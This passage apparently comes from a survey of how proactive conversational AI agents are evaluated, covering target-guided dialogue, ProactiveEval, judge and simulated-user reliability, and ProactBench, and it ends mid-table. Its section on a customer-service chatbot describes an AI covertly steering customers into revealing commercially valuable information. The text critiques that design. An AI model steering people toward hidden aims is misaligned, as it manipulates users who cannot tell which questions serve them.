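Suppose an agent has five such conversations. Three reach the target, at turns 3, 4 and 6, and the other two never do. The success rates are

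$$\text{SR@4} = \frac{2}{5} = 40\% \qquad \text{SR@8} = \frac{3}{5} = 60\%$$

The average number of turns depends on how failed conversations are counted. Leaving them out gives $(3+4+6)/3 = 4.3$. Counting each as eight turns gives $(3+4+6+8+8)/5 = 5.8$. Even the second figure understates how many turns the agent needs, since a conversation that stopped at turn 8 would have needed at least nine turns to succeed. A plot of the success rate at every turn avoids this choice. Here the rate would be 0% for the first two turns, then 20%, 40%, 40%, 60%, 60% and 60%.

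Tang, Zhao and colleagues used 500 simulated conversations for each agent and averaged the number of turns over the successful ones only. The last column below shows their results recalculated with each failure counted as eight turns.

| Agent | Success | Turns, successes only | Turns, failures as eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats without a target | 9.8% | 3.26 | 7.54 |
| Same agent with the closeness rule | 67.2% | 6.56 | 7.03 |
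| Full system | 75.0% | 4.20 | 5.15 |

The agent with no target looks fastest in the third column and slowest in the fourth. It succeeds only by luck, probably early in the conversation, when the opening topic is already close to the target. Its 9.8% success rate is still a useful baseline because it shows how often ordinary chat would reach the target without guidance. When people replaced the simulated user, the rate was 18% of 50 conversations. Few later papers report this baseline.

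A conversation can also count as a success when the agent's reply makes no sense. In one such conversation with the full system, the target was "listen" and the user had just said they played a lot of sports. The agent asked what kind of music and told the user to listen to classical.

### Scoring smoothness

Success rates therefore need to be reported with a measure of smoothness. In the 2019 paper, people who had talked to the agents rated smoothness from 1 to 5, and the full system scored 3.40, compared with 3.26 for the agent with no target. The raters had just learned what the target was, which may have made them notice the steering more, or forgive it. *Target-Guided Open-Domain Conversation Planning* (2022), which has models plan a conversation from an opening line to a target word, adds a rating for how often such a conversation would occur. This rating is useful because a conversation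 can be smooth at every step and still be unrealistic.

Coherence can also be measured automatically, by calculating how similar each reply is in meaning to the message before it. Yang and colleagues warn that neither a higher similarity score nor fewer turns is always better. An agent could score high on similarity by repeating the user's words, or finish in very few turns by stating the target abruptly. The human conversations in TGConv have an average similarity of only 0.32.

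### ChatGPT and Vicuna in 2023

In their earlier prompting study, Deng and colleagues also used TGConv to test Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters, and an early version of ChatGPT. They compared the same three kinds of prompt: an ordinary prompt, one that asks the model to choose an act (here the next topic), and one that asks it to reason before choosing. The table shows results for easy targets when the prompt included one worked example. Human raters scored coherence from 0 to 2.

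| System | Success within eight turns | Turns, successes only | Automatic coherence | Human-rated coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopKG | 48.9% | 3.95 | 0.31 | 1.42 |
| Vicuna, ordinary prompt | 62.7% | 2.83 | 0.45 | 1.37 |
| Vicuna, reasoning first | 72.3% | 3.55 | 0.52 | 1.57 |
| ChatGPT, ordinary prompt | 96.3% | 2.42 | 0.42 | 0.97 |
| ChatGPT, choosing a topic | 90.7% | 2.86 | 0.36 | 1.24 |
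| ChatGPT, reasoning first | 95.9% | 2.63 | 0.45 | 1.20 |

ChatGPT reached nearly every target, mostly by moving to it too quickly, and human raters found its conversations the least coherent of any system's. The automatic coherence score still puts ChatGPT well above TopKG, probably because it compares only neighbouring messages, while the raters judged the whole conversation. On hard targets, which are rare words, TopKG's success rate fell to 27.3%, but ChatGPT's was still 93.5%.

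The researchers concluded that reasoning first makes the transitions smoother, which holds for Vicuna on easy targets. For ChatGPT, simply choosing a topic first helped about as much, though it reduced success more. In the study's other tests, neither model asked helpful clarification questions under ordinary prompting, and ChatGPT tended to give in when bargaining over a price.

These models are long out of date, but the result made success rate on single-word targets a less useful measure. A general-purpose model could already reach 96% of targets, which leaves little room to distinguish good agents from better ones.

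### ProactiveEval

*ProactiveEval* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) replaced the target word with a plan. The paper appeared in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. Its two-part test covers 328 situations in six areas: recommendation, persuasion, ambiguous instructions, following up on earlier conversations, help with computer problems, and assistance through smart glasses.

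In target planning, the model reads a description of the user and of an event that gives it a reason to speak. It then writes a target and the steps towards it. GPT-4o compares this plan with a reference plan and scores it from 1 to 10, where 10 means the model's plan is better than the reference.

In dialogue guidance, the model receives a target and steps, opens the conversation and tries to lead a simulated user to the target within six turns. GPT-4o plays the user at three levels of agreeableness, and less agreeable users put up more resistance. It then gives the conversation one overall score from 1 to 10, based on five qualities:

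- Effectiveness, which here means leading the user step by step instead of saying everything in one message.
- Personalisation to what the model knows about the user.
- An active tone that suits the situation.
- Engagement, through clear and short messages.
- Naturalness, with no odd formatting or leaked instructions.

The definition of effectiveness no longer rewards an agent for rushing, which corrects the fault seen with ChatGPT. But readers can't tell from the overall score how often a model reached the target, and a model that converses pleasantly but misses the target might score as well as one that reaches it clumsily.

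GPT-4o also generated the situations. To make them difficult, the researchers scattered the important details and added irrelevant ones until at most one of three test models found the reference target. Five leading models then voted on whether the reference really was the best target. The vote is a sensible safeguard, because the test models can also miss the reference when a situation has several reasonable targets. This ambiguity may partly explain why planning scores were generally lowest for persuasion, where it is rarely obvious what an agent should persuade someone to do.

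The paper tests 22 models. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average score for planning, at 7.60, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest for guidance, at 9.01. A newer version of Qwen3-235B came within 0.03 of Claude, a gap too small to mean much. Planning separates the models better than guidance does. Planning scores ranged from 4.93 to 7.60, while the guidance scores of models that answered without reasoning first all fell between 8.06 and 9.01.

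Six of the models can run with or without reasoning, which gives the cleanest view of its effect.

| Model | Planning, without → with reasoning | Guidance, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.05 → 6.51 | 8.50 → 8.38 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.91 → 6.70 | 8.61 → 8.43 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.67 → 6.98 | 8.61 → 8.55 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.43 → 6.81 | 8.55 → 8.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.25 → 6.52 | 8.34 → 8.43 |
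| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.39 → 7.40 | 9.01 → 8.95 |

Reasoning raised planning scores by 0.37 on average, though not for Claude, and made little difference to guidance scores, which fell by an average of 0.09. The lowest guidance scores, between 6.8 and 7.5, came from three small models that were trained on DeepSeek-R1's output and may have other weaknesses.

Liu and colleagues examined the conversations to find the cause of the decline. With reasoning on, the Qwen models put more steps into each message, especially the first, whereas Claude and Gemini introduced steps gradually with or without reasoning. Some reasoning models also printed labels such as "sub-target 1" or wrote several turns at once without waiting for the user. Reasoning had benefits too. Fewer conversations opened with "sounds like...", which is odd before the user has spoken, and some reasoning models did better with disagreeable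 users.

In a smaller test, the researchers withheld the target. Claude's guidance score without reasoning fell from 8.92 to 7.98, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's fell from 8.15 to 6.05. The main guidance scores therefore measure how well a model pursues a target chosen for it, and a small model that seems competent at this may struggle when it has to find its own target.

To check the judge, the researchers scored 50 sampled targets and dialogues themselves. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises small differences less than large ones, was 0.826 for planning and 0.721 for guidance. Agreement was good on both, though the raters had also designed the scoring.

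### Probing customers for information

In most of these tests, the target is harmless. *Towards Proactive Information Probing*, the 2026 study of customer-service chatbots, gives the agent a target with commercial value. In its example, a customer asks why the price of iron ore is still rising. The chatbot says prices have been volatile, then asks whether the customer has been tracking inventory levels. The customer mentions a serious backlog, and the company can feed that information into its pricing models.

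The chatbot ProChatIP has a small separate model that decides at each turn whether to probe. This model learned first from 600 synthetic conversations showing good and bad moments to probe, then through reinforcement learning. It receives a large reward when a probe gets the information and a penalty when the user refuses. It is also rewarded for backing off after a refusal and heavily penalised for staying passive two turns in a row.

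The main measures are the success rate, the average number of turns over all conversations, and the rejected probing rate, which is the share of probes that users refuse or ignore. These are the results with 1,200 simulated customers and GPT-4o mini writing the replies, averaged over two sets of financial questions:

| Chatbot | Success | Average turns | Rejected probing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers questions only | 0% | 7.57 | 0% |
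| Prompted to probe | 85.8% | 3.09 | 50.3% |
| ProChatIP | 87.4% | 1.92 | 24.6% |

ProChatIP got barely more information than the prompted chatbot, but it annoyed people less. Assuming every probe that wasn't rejected succeeded, ProChatIP made about 0.3 unwelcome probes per conversation, compared with 0.9 for the prompted chatbot. The first chatbot's 0% is uninformative because it never probed.

The average number of turns is harder to interpret. The researchers treat a low average as less effort for the customer. But a conversation ends as soon as the chatbot has the information the company wants, and in training the researchers told the simulated customers to reveal their own query gradually. The average of 1.92 turns therefore measures how quickly the company got its information, and some customers may not have finished asking their question by then. The study also reports that ProChatIP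 responded to 98.7% of queries, but this figure counts both correct and incorrect responses.

With GPT-4o mini, reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, raised the average success rate from 76% to 87%. But it also raised the rejected probing rate from 14% to 25%, and satisfaction, as scored by a model judge, fell from 4.4 to 4.2 out of 5. With a smaller Qwen model, satisfaction rose slightly, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. The success rate alone would have shown an improvement in both cases.

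Six people also played customers, and ProChatIP again did best. The researchers gave the participants both their queries and the information that the chatbot wanted, so they lost nothing by revealing it. A real iron ore trader might be less willing to share such information.

### Whose goal does a success rate measure?

A success rate measures how often the agent achieves the goal of whoever set the target. In the probing study, the company sets the target, and the paper calls the chatbot's purpose "system-centric". The target in TGConv represents nobody's goal, because it is just the last word in a chain. ProactiveEval's targets are mostly meant to help the user, but its scoring doesn't separately check whether the user wanted to reach the target.

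Steering a conversation has a good case when the user would welcome it. Tang, Zhao and colleagues mention education and therapy as uses for target-guided agents, and in both it can help not to reveal the target at first. A tutor who wants a pupil to notice a mistake will ask about the step where it happened, because giving the answer would spoil the exercise. A patient who came to talk about headaches may be glad that the conversation turned to sleep. Both the pupil and the patient have asked for this general kind of help, and they would probably approve of the target if they learned of it later.

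Hidden aims that serve somebody else are a different matter, even when the conversation is pleasant. A hotel guest who doesn't know that the agent sells boat trips will take its praise of the river as friendly advice, when they might otherwise have been sceptical. The customer who mentions a backlog can't ask for anything in return, or decide to keep quiet, without knowing that the information is valuable. In their survey, Deng and colleagues call proactivity a "double-edged sword" and list the misuse of personal information among its dangers. The probing paper condemns using its methods to collect private data or sensitive corporate information, but none of its measures would detect a chatbot doing so.

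People generally expect a company's chatbot to serve the company, much as they expect a shop assistant to sell, but customers can't tell from this which of the chatbot's questions are for their benefit.

Measuring smoothness makes the problem worse, because the agent gets the same high score whether or not the user would welcome the target. A smooth transition is polite if they would, but otherwise it makes the steering harder to notice. Measuring rejected probes has a similar weakness, since customers can't refuse a probe they take for small talk.

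At present, an agent gets the same score whether users are glad to be led to the target or would have refused to go there. In the 2019 experiment, the researchers showed participants the target after each conversation and asked whether the agent had reached it. They could also have asked whether participants minded being led there, and reported the success rate separately for those who did. This simple addition would help, although the answers would be imperfect because skilful steering may itself persuade people not to mind.

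## How reliable are the judges and simulated users behind the scores?

Most of the scores described so far depend on a judge deciding whether a response was proactive, and many also depend on a language model playing the user. Mistakes by either can change an agent's score even when the agent has not changed.

### Who does the labelling

Researchers label responses in three ways. Human annotators read the transcript and apply written guidelines. A classifier trained on human labels can label new responses with little further effort, but it may fail on responses unlike those in its training data. A language model prompted to judge responses needs only instructions and perhaps a few examples, so its labels depend heavily on the prompt.

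Brenna and colleagues had human annotators label their 151 dialogues between people. They revised their guidelines after a pilot, then had two experienced annotators label the same 15% of the material before labelling the rest. An utterance counted as proactive if any part of it was. In one dialogue, a job seeker wants to move back to Florence, and the adviser replies that there is nothing suitable there but there are openings in Rome. The reply is proactive because the job seeker hadn't asked about Rome. When one person couldn't do what the other wanted, a proactive utterance followed 57% of the time on average.

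### Cohen's kappa

Two annotators can agree on most utterances while disagreeing about which ones are proactive. For example, a person and a model judge might each label 15 out of 100 utterances as proactive, which is about the share in these dialogues, but choose different ones.

| | Judge: proactive | Judge: passive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: proactive | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Person: passive | 8 | 77 | 85 |
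| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 84 utterances, which sounds good, but the judge missed more than half of those the person called proactive. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement $p_e$ that they would reach by chance if each handed out the same number of labels at random. Here that is $0.15 \times 0.15 + 0.85 \times 0.85 = 0.745$. With $p_o$ as the observed agreement,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.84 - 0.745}{1 - 0.745} = 0.37$$

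A judge that labelled every utterance passive would have a kappa of 0, yet it would agree with the person 85% of the time, slightly more often than this judge does.

The two annotators reached an average kappa of 0.77. If 15% of utterances were proactive, they would have agreed on about 94% of all utterances. Their agreement was lower on WhatsApp chats (0.63) and on chats from an Ubuntu support forum (0.41), where several people often talk at once. We can hardly expect a model judge to settle cases on which careful people disagree this much.

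### Can a model recognise a proactive utterance?

GPT-4o averaged 73% accuracy and a kappa of 0.46 on the balanced snippets that Brenna and Magnini took from the same dialogues. It did best on an Italian collection called NESPOLE! (86%, kappa 0.72) and worst on the WhatsApp and Ubuntu chats (64%, kappa 0.27).

GPT-4o's labels depended heavily on the prompt. In a trial on 50 snippets, 25 of them proactive, it labelled 30 as proactive when the prompt contained no examples and 16 when it contained 15 examples. Changing the order of the same 12 examples varied its accuracy from 66% to 76%. Two papers that use the same model as judge but different prompts could therefore report quite different rates of proactive behaviour for the same agent.

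Errors like these do more damage when proactive utterances are rare. On average, GPT-4o caught 67% of the proactive utterances and wrongly flagged about 21% of the others. In ordinary dialogue with 15% proactive utterances, it would report a rate of

$$0.15 \times 0.67 + 0.85 \times 0.21 = 28\%$$

This is nearly double the true rate, and almost two thirds of the flagged utterances would be false alarms. Kappa would also fall from 0.46 to about 0.34, even though the judge makes the same kinds of error.

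A researcher who has people label a random sample can correct for this. If $s$ is the share of proactive utterances that the judge catches and $q$ is the share of others that it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{reported rate} - q}{s - q}$$

With the figures above, this recovers the 15%. But $s$ and $q$ may differ between agents. A talkative agent might set off more false alarms than a terse one, so each agent needs its own human-labelled sample.

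### An answer plus something extra

*Redefining Proactivity for Information Seeking Dialogue* (2024) tried several kinds of automatic label for proactive responses, which it defines as an answer plus a "proactive element", either a follow-up question or additional information. For example, if a user asks how far honey bees travel from their hive, an agent might give the distance and then offer to explain how bees forage.

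Additional information must be relevant, go beyond the answer and sound natural in speech. A follow-up question must be relevant and specific, and must not ask the user for information. That last rule excludes clarification and preference elicitation, so "Which Cambridge?" would fail. The definition also doesn't require the facts to be correct.

The researchers took 1,000 queries from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries with answers. Crowdworkers wrote one response of each kind to every query, which produced 2,000 single-turn dialogues. The researchers then tried four automatic metrics:

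- Falcon-40B, an open language model, rated each response from 0 to 1.
- Two small classifiers, one for each kind of element, estimated whether the response was valid.
- A language model wrote the user's next message several times, and another model measured how positive those messages were.
- A formula compared the meaning of the query $Q$ with that of the response $R$, and parts of the response with each other.

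With $B(Q,R)$ for the first similarity, $\bar{B}(R)$ for the second and $\alpha$ for the weight between them, the formula is

$$\text{follow-up question: } \alpha B(Q,R) + (1-\alpha)\bar{B}(R)$$

$$\text{additional information: } \alpha B(Q,R) + (1-\alpha)\big(1-\bar{B}(R)\big)$$

The first term rewards both follow-up questions and additional information for being relevant. The second rewards questions for staying close to the answer, as a sign that they are specific, and additional information for differing from the answer, as a sign that it is new.

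The table shows how well each metric correlated with human labels, where 1 would be perfect.

| Metric | Follow-up question | Additional information |
|---|---|---|
| Model's rating | −0.07 | 0.16 |
| Classifier | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Simulated user's reaction | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Similarity formula | 0.46 | 0.58 |

The paper calls these correlations high, but even the best explains only about a third of the variation in the labels (the square of the correlation). The test was probably also easier than real use, because the 500 bad responses came from a model told to write bad ones, and some were completely irrelevant. The classifier for follow-up questions was right 84% of the time on its own small test set but barely correlated with the labels here, where many of the bad questions were merely too general.

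Falcon's ratings of follow-up questions were useless. Current models would surely do better, but without the human labels, nobody could have known this about Falcon.

### Fifty conversations with a simulated user

The same paper reports a simulation that seems to show a large benefit from proactive responses. Falcon-40B played both the user and the agent in 50 conversations that started from queries in the paper's dataset. When the agent only answered, about 94% of conversations ended after one turn, compared with 22% when it also asked follow-up questions and 34% when it also gave additional information. The simulated user stayed for an average of 3.9 turns with the agent that asked follow-up questions and 3.2 with the one that gave additional information.

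This is weak evidence that anybody would benefit. The simulated user had no reason for asking, nothing else to do and unlimited patience, so an irrelevant offer had no drawback for it. The design also favours the proactive agents, because the obvious reply to "Would you like to know...?" is "Yes", while a plain answer is more naturally met with "Thank you".

The published transcripts show the problem. In one, the user asks who played William Beech in *Goodnight Mr Tom*. The agent names an actor, offers to describe his career, and moves on to Shakespeare's greatest plays and then to the main character of *King Lear*. The user says yes every time, and the agent finally offers to reveal the name of the king in *King Lear*. In another version, the agent names a different actor, so at least one answer is wrong, but neither user objects. A single correct answer would have been more useful to a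 person who wanted the actor's name.

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) also used queries from Natural Questions to test this willingness to be led. The assistant said that it didn't know the answer and suggested another subject. GPT-4o, prompted to play the user, stuck to its original question only 71% of the time. UserLM-8b, a small model that the researchers trained on real users' messages, did so 95% of the time. Some real people would take up the suggestion too, and the test has no human figure for comparison. The researchers did compare the models with real users on when conversations ended. The prompted models predicted this with an F1 of at most 15%, and UserLM-8b scored 64%.

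### How simulated users differ from people

The cleanest comparisons replace the simulated user with people and keep everything else the same. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, with 451 people, 31 simulators and 165 customer-service tasks from a benchmark called τ-bench. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns as the user, compared with 15% for people. 1% of its turns were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulators tended to give details such as order numbers at once, and they complained less than people did. The agent completed 64% of tasks with people and up to 78% with simulators.

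In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used the retail tasks from the same benchmark. Changing only the model that played the user moved the agent's success rate from 67% to 76%. On 18 tasks chosen to cover every level of difficulty, the agent succeeded with 45% of American participants, close to the 50% in simulated runs. But simulation overestimated success on some tasks and underestimated it on others. On tasks where the agent had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded with only 39% of people, and on those where it had always failed, it succeeded with 31%. Part of the second gap may be chance, since the researchers identified the hardest tasks from just five runs each. Simulated success rates were also further off for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20 points on average) than for speakers of Standard American English (12 points).

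In a test of clarification, the most important differences between simulated and real users are how much they volunteer and how long they put up with questions. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared about 1,000 real conversations with simulated ones about the same tasks. Real users wrote 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2, playing a persona suited to the task, wrote 2,102 in the same number of turns. Simulated users also revealed more about themselves and gave more positive feedback. An agent has less need to ask questions when the user explains everything unprompted. VagueBench avoids this problem because its simulated user withholds details, but that user never tires of questions.

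Simulated users do not always match real people's patience with questions. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), participants answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, which the simulator's rule for impatience did not predict. The researchers suspect that people stop once they feel they have said enough. If so, patience depends on the quality of the earlier questions, and a simulator that allows every agent the same number of questions will not reproduce this effect.

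Some simulated users push back more often than real ones. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined how users respond when an assistant challenges or endorses something they have said. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. A recent GPT model playing the user pushed back after 27.1% of each. It mostly objected when the assistant's position was factually wrong, even if the simulated user was supposed to hold that position. Two Claude models responded to challenges much as people do, but pushed back far more often overall. In target-guided conversation, someone who resists being steered towards a boat trip usually just doesn't want one, and a simulator that objects mainly to factual errors may not capture that.

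A more difficult simulated user isn't necessarily more realistic either. When Naous and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with UserLM-8b as the user, an assistant's score on coding and mathematics problems fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. They consider the lower score more realistic. But in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, UserLM-8b resembled people less than most of the leading general-purpose models did, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Some of the drop may therefore come from the small model's errors.

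Simulated users are best supported as a way to rank assistants. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people used an assistant for mathematics tutoring or writing. They gave simulators detailed profiles of those people, including their writing style and knowledge. The resulting scores for assistants had a rank correlation with people's ratings of 0.77 for tutoring and 0.70 for writing, up from 0.61 and 0.55 without profiles. A simulator can therefore help identify the better of two agents even if the absolute scores are wrong. However, the profiles came from the real conversations, so this method still requires recruiting people first.

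### Which safeguards help

Fixing the rubric and the main test in advance stops researchers from choosing whichever definition gives the best result. Huang wrote down the main analysis before the judge's final run, but after seeing preliminary results from an earlier run.

Using a judge from another company's model family guards against a model favouring its own style. In Huang's study, a GPT judge and a Claude judge agreed with a kappa of 0.63 to 0.75. But when two more judges labelled the data, one judge's labels showed the same difference between real and simulated users, while the other's showed almost none. This level of agreement between two judges therefore didn't guarantee that another judge would reproduce the main result.

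Different models can also make the same errors. In *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026), six models from four families answered survey questions as people from 12 countries. About 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all six, and comparing the models with one another could not have revealed this shared error. The study covered opinions, not dialogue, but judges that all favour long, polite replies would have the same problem. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a model judge rated simulated users above a human reference set, 0.85 to 0.77, partly because their conversations were longer. A model's high realism rating is therefore poor evidence that a simulated user behaves like a person.

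Only people can reveal errors that all the models share. Liu and colleagues labelled 90 conversations by hand to check their model's annotations. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), a benchmark for clarifying software requirements, bases its simulated users on real interactions. Two annotators who didn't know which persona was which checked that the personas behaved differently. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), nine people read logged conversations from the user's side to check whether the simulated user had stopped where a person would. This test is sensible and easy to run, although reading about six questions is less tiresome than answering them.

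Zhou and colleagues recommend testing agents broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents rank the same. For proactive agents, the smaller test should include an agent that answers without asking questions, because a simulator that doesn't model impatience is most likely to be wrong about whether asking was worth the user's time.

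## Does skill at answering questions predict proactive behaviour?

Most scores that developers publish for language models come from question-answering benchmarks, such as MMLU, which contains multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. Each question is written to include everything needed to answer it. The model replies once, and a program or a judge compares the reply with the right answer. These conditions make the scores easy to reproduce, but they also leave the model no reason to ask for clarification.

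To see why, suppose that a user wants a hotel in Cambridge and the agent guesses the right city with probability $p$. Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so that guessing is worth $p$ on average. Asking "Which Cambridge?" costs the user a little effort, $c$, but then leads to the right answer. Over the whole conversation, asking is better whenever

$$1 - c > p$$

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, asking a question first deducts 0.1, and the user's reply always lets the agent answer correctly. An agent that guesses right 70% of the time then averages 0.7 by guessing and 0.9 by asking. A benchmark that scores only the agent's first reply gives the question 0, so guessing scores higher even if the agent is right only 5% of the time.

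People often leave things out of their requests. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which annotators had to convey a complete instruction to a model by chat and did so only 34% of the time.

### The same instructions, whole and in pieces

Laban and colleagues took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each one into pieces. In one original problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he will take to reach 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for his snowball fight, then adds one fact per message.

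The instructions covered six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, writing commands for other software (which the paper calls "actions"), solving arithmetic problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each of three forms: the original, all the pieces in one message, and one piece per turn from a simulated user.

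The models kept 95% of their original scores on average when they got all the pieces in one message, so cutting up the instructions did little harm in itself. Their scores fell by 39% when they got one piece per turn. The simulated user reworded each piece to suit the conversation but was told to keep its content, so most of this loss probably comes from spreading the information over several turns.

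| Model | Code, complete | Code, in pieces | Actions, complete | Actions, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 44.8 | 31.5 | 83.5 | 55.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.0 | 65.6 | 95.4 | 33.3 |
| Command A | 72.0 | 44.9 | 98.5 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.6 | 72.6 | 94.7 | 62.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.4 | 68.1 | 97.8 | 36.3 |

A model's score on complete instructions predicts its score on instructions that arrive in pieces much better for code than for actions. Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between the two scores is 0.95 for code but only 0.54 for actions. On actions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Command A are within a point of each other when the instruction is complete, but Command A scores twice as high when the instruction arrives in pieces. Claude 3 Haiku even overtakes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer and generally much stronger model. Some of this reordering is a ceiling effect,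 because nine of the models scored between 94 and 99 on complete actions and tiny differences decided their order.

The experiment only partly tests asking, because the simulated user reveals another piece on every turn whether or not the model asks for it. A model that never asks still has all the facts by the end. The model can also try several answers, and the conversation stops as soon as one is right. The models still did badly, which suggests that they had trouble waiting for the facts or recovering after answering too early.

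On the code and arithmetic problems, models averaged 30.9 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they first attempted one in the last fifth. GPT-4o averaged 36.0 and 90.4, respectively. Early and late first attempts could not be compared on the other four tasks because the models usually attempted an answer on the first turn. Two of those tasks required an answer every turn.

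However, the models chose when to answer, and they may have waited longer on easier problems. A second experiment provides stronger evidence. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received all the pieces in one message. When it received the pieces one at a time and then a message restating them all, it scored 76.6. It had the same facts both times and more attempts the second time, so something in the earlier conversation, most likely its own premature answers, lowered its score by about 14 points. The models' answers also grew longer with each attempt, possibly because they were revising their old guesses instead of discarding them.

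Most of the loss was in consistency. Each model's best runs were only 16% worse than with complete instructions, but the gap between its best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. So the models were often able to solve a problem given in pieces, but they didn't do so reliably. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others. The newest of the 15 models date from spring 2025, and current models may lose less.

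### People using the same models for medical advice

The users in that experiment were simulated and always supplied the missing facts in the end. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied real people in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They asked each of 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having the symptoms described in one or two of ten written scenarios. Participants decided what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three groups had to consult a model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

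In the study, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they received the whole scenario, as doctors had written it, and answered the questions themselves. Participants who chatted with the models identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, based on the participants' own final answers. Because the two figures differ in both the information provided and who answered, the 60-point drop does not measure how much worse the models' advice became.

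Bean and colleagues also recorded what the models said during the chats, which makes it possible to divide up the drop.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, at some point in the chat | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant, in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

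The rate at which the models named a right condition fell by an average of 26 points when they had to rely on what participants told them. The rate for participants' final answers was at least another 34 points lower, so more than half of the total drop happened after a model had already named a right condition. Participants had good reason to overlook it, because the models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per chat and only 34% of the suggestions were right.

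The scoring may also overstate how well the models performed alone. An answer counted as correct if any listed condition was right, and wrong ones carried no penalty, which favoured longer lists. Participants listed only 1.3 conditions on average.

Bean and colleagues don't report how often the models asked questions, but they read 30 of the chats closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out important information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked; in the other nine, they never did. The researchers point out that doctors interview patients because patients don't know which symptoms matter, and that a model advising the public would need the same skill. This is plausible, but 30 chats are too few to estimate how much of the 26 points the models could have recovered by asking better questions.

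The models alone decided correctly what to do 56.3% of the time, while no group of participants using them exceeded 44.2%. The control group did about as well on this decision as the participants with models, and was clearly better at naming conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of success.

The researchers also tested directly whether scores on MedQA, a question set based on medical licensing exams, predict any of this. They picked 236 MedQA questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the scenarios. The models usually passed. Their scores on each topic were largely uncorrelated with how well participants did on the matching scenario, and in several cases a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while participants using it scored below 20%. With only three models, however, the comparison is mainly between medical topics, so it can't show whether people would do better with a model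 that scores higher on MedQA overall. A simulated patient would not have revealed the problem either. When GPT-4o played the participant, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its results by scenario were unrelated to people's.

### ProactBench and the needs that users don't state

*ProactBench* comes closest to answering this section's question, since it compares proactivity scores with ordinary benchmark scores for the same 16 models. It uses an unusual definition of proactivity, which covers responses that act on a need the conversation implies but the user hasn't stated, and explicitly excludes clarification questions. This is most similar to enriched dialogue in the 2023 survey's taxonomy, in which the agent adds useful information that the user didn't request.

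In each test conversation, the user has a plan that they don't state. In one, a shop worker asks for help turning eight weeks of figures on cash differences and waste into a one-page summary. The worker wants to prepare for a short meeting with the manager and ask for more responsibility, but never says so. The worker does mention a meeting the manager has scheduled, their own weekly notes on their work, and their nearly spotless recent records.

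Three models take part in creating a conversation. A planner decides which details to reveal and when. A second model turns the planner's orders into messages from a user with a particular personality, in one of 24 styles of writing. The third is the assistant, which sees only the chat. At certain points, called triggers, the planner writes down what would count as a pass, a partial pass or a fail before the assistant replies. This order matters, because a rubric written afterwards could reward whatever the assistant happened to say. There are three types of trigger:

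- **Emergent**, in turns 1 to 3. The assistant has to infer a need from a single detail. For instance, a user who wants an outline for a design review mentions that the coordinator is away this week. To pass, the assistant should see that this puts the schedule at risk.
- **Critical**, in turns 4 to 7. The assistant has to combine several details into a new conclusion.
- **Recovery**, in turns 8 to 10. The user has said that the task is finished, and the assistant has to add something useful that is tied to an earlier detail. When one user signs off by saying that they will load their hatchback after work, a good reply advises packing in reverse order, so that the things they need first come out first.

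A general offer of more help always fails, which settles the awkward case of polite closing offers in the strictest way.

The researchers created 198 conversations with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant. Each of the 16 models then wrote its own reply at the 624 triggers, and GPT-5.4 scored the replies against the planner's rubrics. All the models therefore faced identical situations, at the price of continuing a conversation that another model had conducted. These are the pass rates for half of the models, which the researchers tested in April 2026:

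| Model | Emergent | Critical | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
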